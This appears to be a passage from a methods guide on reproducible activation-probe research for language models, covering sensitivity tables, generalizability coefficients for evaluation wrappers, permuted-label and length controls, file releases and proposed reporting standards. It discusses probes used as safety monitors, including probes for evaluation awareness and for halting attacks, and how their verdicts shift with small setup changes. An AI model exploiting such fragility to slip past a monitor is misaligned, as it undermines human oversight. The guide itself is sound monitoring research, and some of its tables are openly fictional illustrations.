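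*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports much of this information. It names the software, graphics processor and precision, states that the activations come from the input to a layer's first normalisation step, and lists every pooling method and penalty strength the researchers tried.

### How to report sensitivity

The record describes the settings but not how much the result depends on them. To find out, researchers can change one setting at a time and report every result next to the main one. Each change needs two tests. Retraining the probe shows whether someone who builds their own would reach the same conclusion, while applying the saved probe shows whether others can reuse it. For the fictional study, the results might look like this:

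| Change | AUROC, retrained probe | AUROC, saved probe | Verdicts that changed, saved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| A question added before the statement | 0.90 | 0.79 | 24% |
| Full stop read instead of the average | 0.92 | 0.86 | 17% |
| BOS token removed | 0.91 | 0.90 | 31% |
| Batch size 1 instead of 16 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0% |

Without the BOS token, the saved probe ranks the statements almost as well as before, but 31% of its predictions change. This change is only detectable by measuring per-example agreement.

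Every difference also needs a confidence interval. Mishra and colleagues resampled their medical facts 1,000 times and always kept the right and wrong answers to a question together, because treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow. Computing the difference between two settings within each resample gives an interval for that difference. In a typical case in their study, eight layers were statistically hard to tell apart from the best one, so choosing a single "best" layer can be arbitrary, and a plot of all layers is more useful.

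### How many wrappers a comparison of models needs

The reliability formula from the wrapper experiment also shows how many wrappers a ranking of models needs. In Noël's notation, the generalizability coefficient for k wrappers and n blocks of test items is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(k·n))

The four variances are:

- σ²_m, the variance between the models' true averages over all possible wrappers and items. This is the signal.
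- σ²_mw, the interaction between model and wrapper, or how much the differences between models depend on the wrapper.
- σ²_mi, the interaction between model and test items.
- σ²_res, everything else that affects models differently, including effects of particular combinations of wrapper and items.

The formula for Eρ² leaves out effects that raise or lower all models' scores equally. These matter only if a paper interprets the score itself, for example by comparing it with a fixed limit. For that case, a second coefficient, Φ, adds them to the denominator. For Noël's Qwen2.5 models with one wrapper and one block of items, Φ was 0.014, slightly below the Eρ² of 0.018.

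Variances of 0.8, 37, 2.8 and 3.5, in percent of the total, approximately reproduce Noël's published values of Eρ². They give:

| Wrappers (k) | Item blocks (n) | Denominator | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 + 37 + 2.8 + 3.5 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.8 + 37 + 0.03 + 0.04 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.8 + 3.7 + 0.7 + 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.8 + 0.37 + 0.7 + 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.8 + 0.37 + 0.03 + 0.00 | 0.67 |

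Using a hundred times as many items barely helps, because the error term of 37 does not shrink as n grows. Adding wrappers shrinks that term but not the item term, which stays at 0.7 with Noël's four blocks, so even unlimited wrappers cannot raise Eρ² much above 0.5. To reach the conventional 0.80, the three error terms must total at most 0.2, a quarter of σ²_m. That would take at least 185 wrappers, even with unlimited items.

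Noël's estimate of about nine wrappers assumes that the models really differ as much as their published scores do. Those scores span 0.102, while the models' averages over all 36 wrappers span only 0.023. The published span is 4.4 times as large, and variance grows with the square of the span, so this assumption raises σ²_m about twentyfold, from 0.8 to 16. With many test items, nine wrappers then give 16 / (16 + 37/9), or 0.80.

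On the OLMo-2 models, where the model itself accounts for a larger share of the variance, the formula gives ten wrappers without that assumption. But both estimates treat every pair of an evaluation text and a deployment text as an independent wrapper, although Noël's 36 pairs combine only six texts of each kind. Accounting for the shared texts lowers the reliability of the full Qwen2.5 design from 0.629 to 0.257 and raises the number of evaluation texts required to 56. Ten wrappers are a reasonable minimum for ranking models, but they do not guarantee a reliable ranking. A paper should also state which texts its wrappers share.

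It isn't always obvious which wordings count as versions of the same wrapper. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using this method for language models that grade texts, recommends having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before data collection. Adding a criterion to a wording changes what is measured, while using near-identical wordings hides the variation the study is supposed to measure. None of this applies to a monitor that will only be used with one fixed instruction, unless its developers make a broader claim.

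### Which controls to run

**Permuted labels.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe reads information from the activations or simply memorises the task. Their main task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising them. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

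| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so the probes seem equally good only if this control is left out. The control also affected the comparison of layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

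For a probe that classifies whole texts, the equivalent is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe and score it on the test set. Each shuffled run must repeat the search for the best layer and position. For an untrained difference of means, the counterpart is Noël's label-permuted floor. If B is the number of shuffled runs, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

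*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that 20 runs are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048. This holds only if the real probe beats all 20.

If the label depends on a token's position, a control that shuffles the labels has to account for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task when inserted into another run. States from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the position. To control for this, the paper shuffled labels only among states from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was still higher than that of the shuffled-label controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

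**A text-only baseline.** The wording of the test texts can give the label away (the surface-form confound). A logistic regression on word frequencies can detect this if it uses the same training and test split as the probe, whereas permuted labels cannot. *Why2Speak* (2026) used such a baseline to check probes that predict whether a model will decide to intervene. The probes were only modestly better than the text classifier before the model had reasoned about the case. They were much better after the reasoning, but the baseline used only the prompt. A stricter baseline would also include the reasoning, which may state the decision outright.

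A **length baseline** uses the number of tokens as the score, so it needs no training. On Noël's test set for refusal, length alone reached an AUROC of 0.799. Kishore shows that scores can be reliable and agree with human judgements but still be biased by length. In a simulation, language-model graders had a built-in bias toward long texts. Their combined scores had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with human scores, but the graders' scores rose 0.23 points more than the human scores for each standard deviation of length, on a scale from 0 to 5.

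If a probe averages over tokens, researchers can rerun it without the BOS token, then without any token that has an extreme norm, and report how many tokens they removed from each class. If it reads only one token, they can report that token's norm relative to the median. When the choice of tokens hardly matters, one sentence is enough to report that. For example, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) combined activations from three positions around an error inserted into a model's reasoning, and removing any one position lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points.

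Running the same pipeline on a model with random weights can also help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe that detected sentiment in 300 film-review sentences with better than chance accuracy, using activations from an untrained BERT model. Even with random weights, averaged activations differ according to the words in the text.

### What to release

Noël could reanalyse the two studies of evaluation awareness only because both groups had released their files. The most useful files are:

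- the probe's weights, constant and threshold, in a form that accepts raw activations
- the score of every test text at every layer and under every wrapper, with labelled axes
- the token ids of every input
- a sample of activations
- the extraction code and the code that trains the probe.

Labelled axes would have prevented the dispute over the two score files whose layer and item axes may be swapped. Token ids are especially useful when a benchmark's licence forbids republishing its text.

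Activations take up more space. In the fictional study, the 33 residual vectors of one token take 0.54 megabytes in float32, so one token from each of the 1,200 statements takes about 650 megabytes. Saving every token of long texts would take far more, so in that case a sample of ten texts is enough.

A hash, a short fingerprint of a file, works well for checking token ids because they must match exactly. It is often too strict for activations, since a single changed bit produces a different hash. Khatri found that at least 99.9% of the float32 prompt activations from Llama and Qwen were identical bit for bit across batch sizes, but those from Gemma were not. Exact matches are even less likely in bfloat16. It is more practical to store a few activation vectors and state how much a replication's values may differ from them.

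Noël also used a script that copies every number in the paper from a results file and stops if the file doesn't record how the activations were pooled. Noël added this check after making an error that it would have caught.

Researchers can show which choices they made before seeing the results by registering those choices in advance, but not by releasing files afterwards. For *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), the researchers chose the layers in a pilot run, registered them with the frozen code before the main study, and then released the values for every layer.

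### Proposals for common standards

Conferences ask for less than this. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors whether their paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. Authors may answer "yes" without releasing code, as the copy of the checklist in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) shows. Noël's difficulties suggest that authors may not know which details others will need. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that researchers often underreport reproducibility, and calls for standard evaluation protocols and reporting practices.

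*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticism of published work, and gradually turn them into guidelines. The proposal is partly modeled on MIAME, a 2001 standard for the minimum information biologists must report about gene-activity experiments. Under the draft guidelines, researchers would fix model versions, tokenizers and seeds, and use a structured format from which an auditor can recompute the statistics. The specific advice on probing is to follow up with causal interventions. These help show whether the model uses the direction the probe found, but they would not necessarily reveal that the code had read the wrong token.

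*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state what they are trying to explain, how uncertain the result is, which meaningless alternatives they tested, and how far the claim extends. It exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers should run the code. They examined 30 interpretability projects and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them. This is not an estimate for published papers, because AI agents had produced 20 of the projects and a missing software package could count as a failure. Their AI reviewer agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checklist items when it could run the code, but on only about 45% when it could only read the code or had no access to it. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts had found,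 and 51 others.

These proposals would work well together, because a reviewer could run the code to check whether it does what a record like the one above describes.

### Are the extra checks worth the effort?

For open models of moderate size, these checks take little computing time. Noël's main experiments covered ten models and took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Tests that permute labels, resample the data or change the pooling method can use stored activations, and only a change to the input or the model requires running the model again. Human reviewers in the study by Bai and colleagues spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. That is little time to spend on a probe that will monitor real users, though it is a lot to ask of a volunteer.

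The number of combinations is a more serious problem. Two BOS settings, three readouts, two scalings, ten wrappers and five layers give 600 versions of one probe. Changing one setting at a time reduces this to 18, but misses cases where two settings matter only together. A compromise is to test every combination of the two most influential settings and vary the others one at a time. AI agents also make larger searches feasible. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a coding agent ran 480 versions of an analysis of brain scans, which showed that the result for one hypothesis depended on the type of estimator.

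A reliability coefficient can also look more precise than the data allow. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to safety scores from five models and obtained a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Values in that range can mean anything from useless to very good measurement. Noël's main estimates come from only four models. Papers should therefore report the interval and the score for every wrapper, and reviewers should not use 0.80 as a pass mark.

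Lan and colleagues discuss the fear that standards will restrict new methods, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The record does not restrict methods, because researchers only have to disclose their choices. It can still create a false sense of rigour, because a complete record can describe a badly designed experiment, which the controls are meant to catch.

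### What to do first

If there isn't time for everything, the measured effects suggest this order:

| Priority | Check | A measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token ids, BOS count, padding and readout position | all 64 labels changed when Kasa and colleagues moved the padding and the code still read the first column |
| 2 | Text-only, length and permuted-label controls | word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.993 on Noël's test set |
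| 3 | Several wrappers, for claims about concepts or comparisons of models | the correlation with model size went from +0.94 to −0.82 |
| 4 | Software version, layer convention and a stored test vector | attacks halted by a saved probe fell from 82% to 12% |
| 5 | Pooling and scaling | taking the maximum instead of the last token lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 |
| 6 | Batch size and precision | 0.08% of verdicts changed at the last prompt token |

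The effects are in different units and come from different models, so the order is partly a judgement. It also reflects the time required, since printing the token ids takes minutes and writing ten good wrappers can take days.

A report on a probe should state the readout position first, even when the code works as intended. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes probes that distinguish short-term from long-term choices. The researchers first read the newline at the end of the chat template, then switched to the last token of the choice itself. Accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2%, and the length of the difference-of-means vector rose from 2.62 to 30.30. The researchers call this a correction, but part of the gain may come from reading a word of the choice directly. Someone who adds the longer vector to a model's activations with a strength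 tuned for the shorter one would change the activations almost twelve times as much as intended.

The order of these checks changes for some models and methods. Scaling comes first for a probe trained by gradient descent on raw activations with extreme values, and precision comes first for Gemma 3 in float16. Batch size moves up the list for probes applied to generated text.
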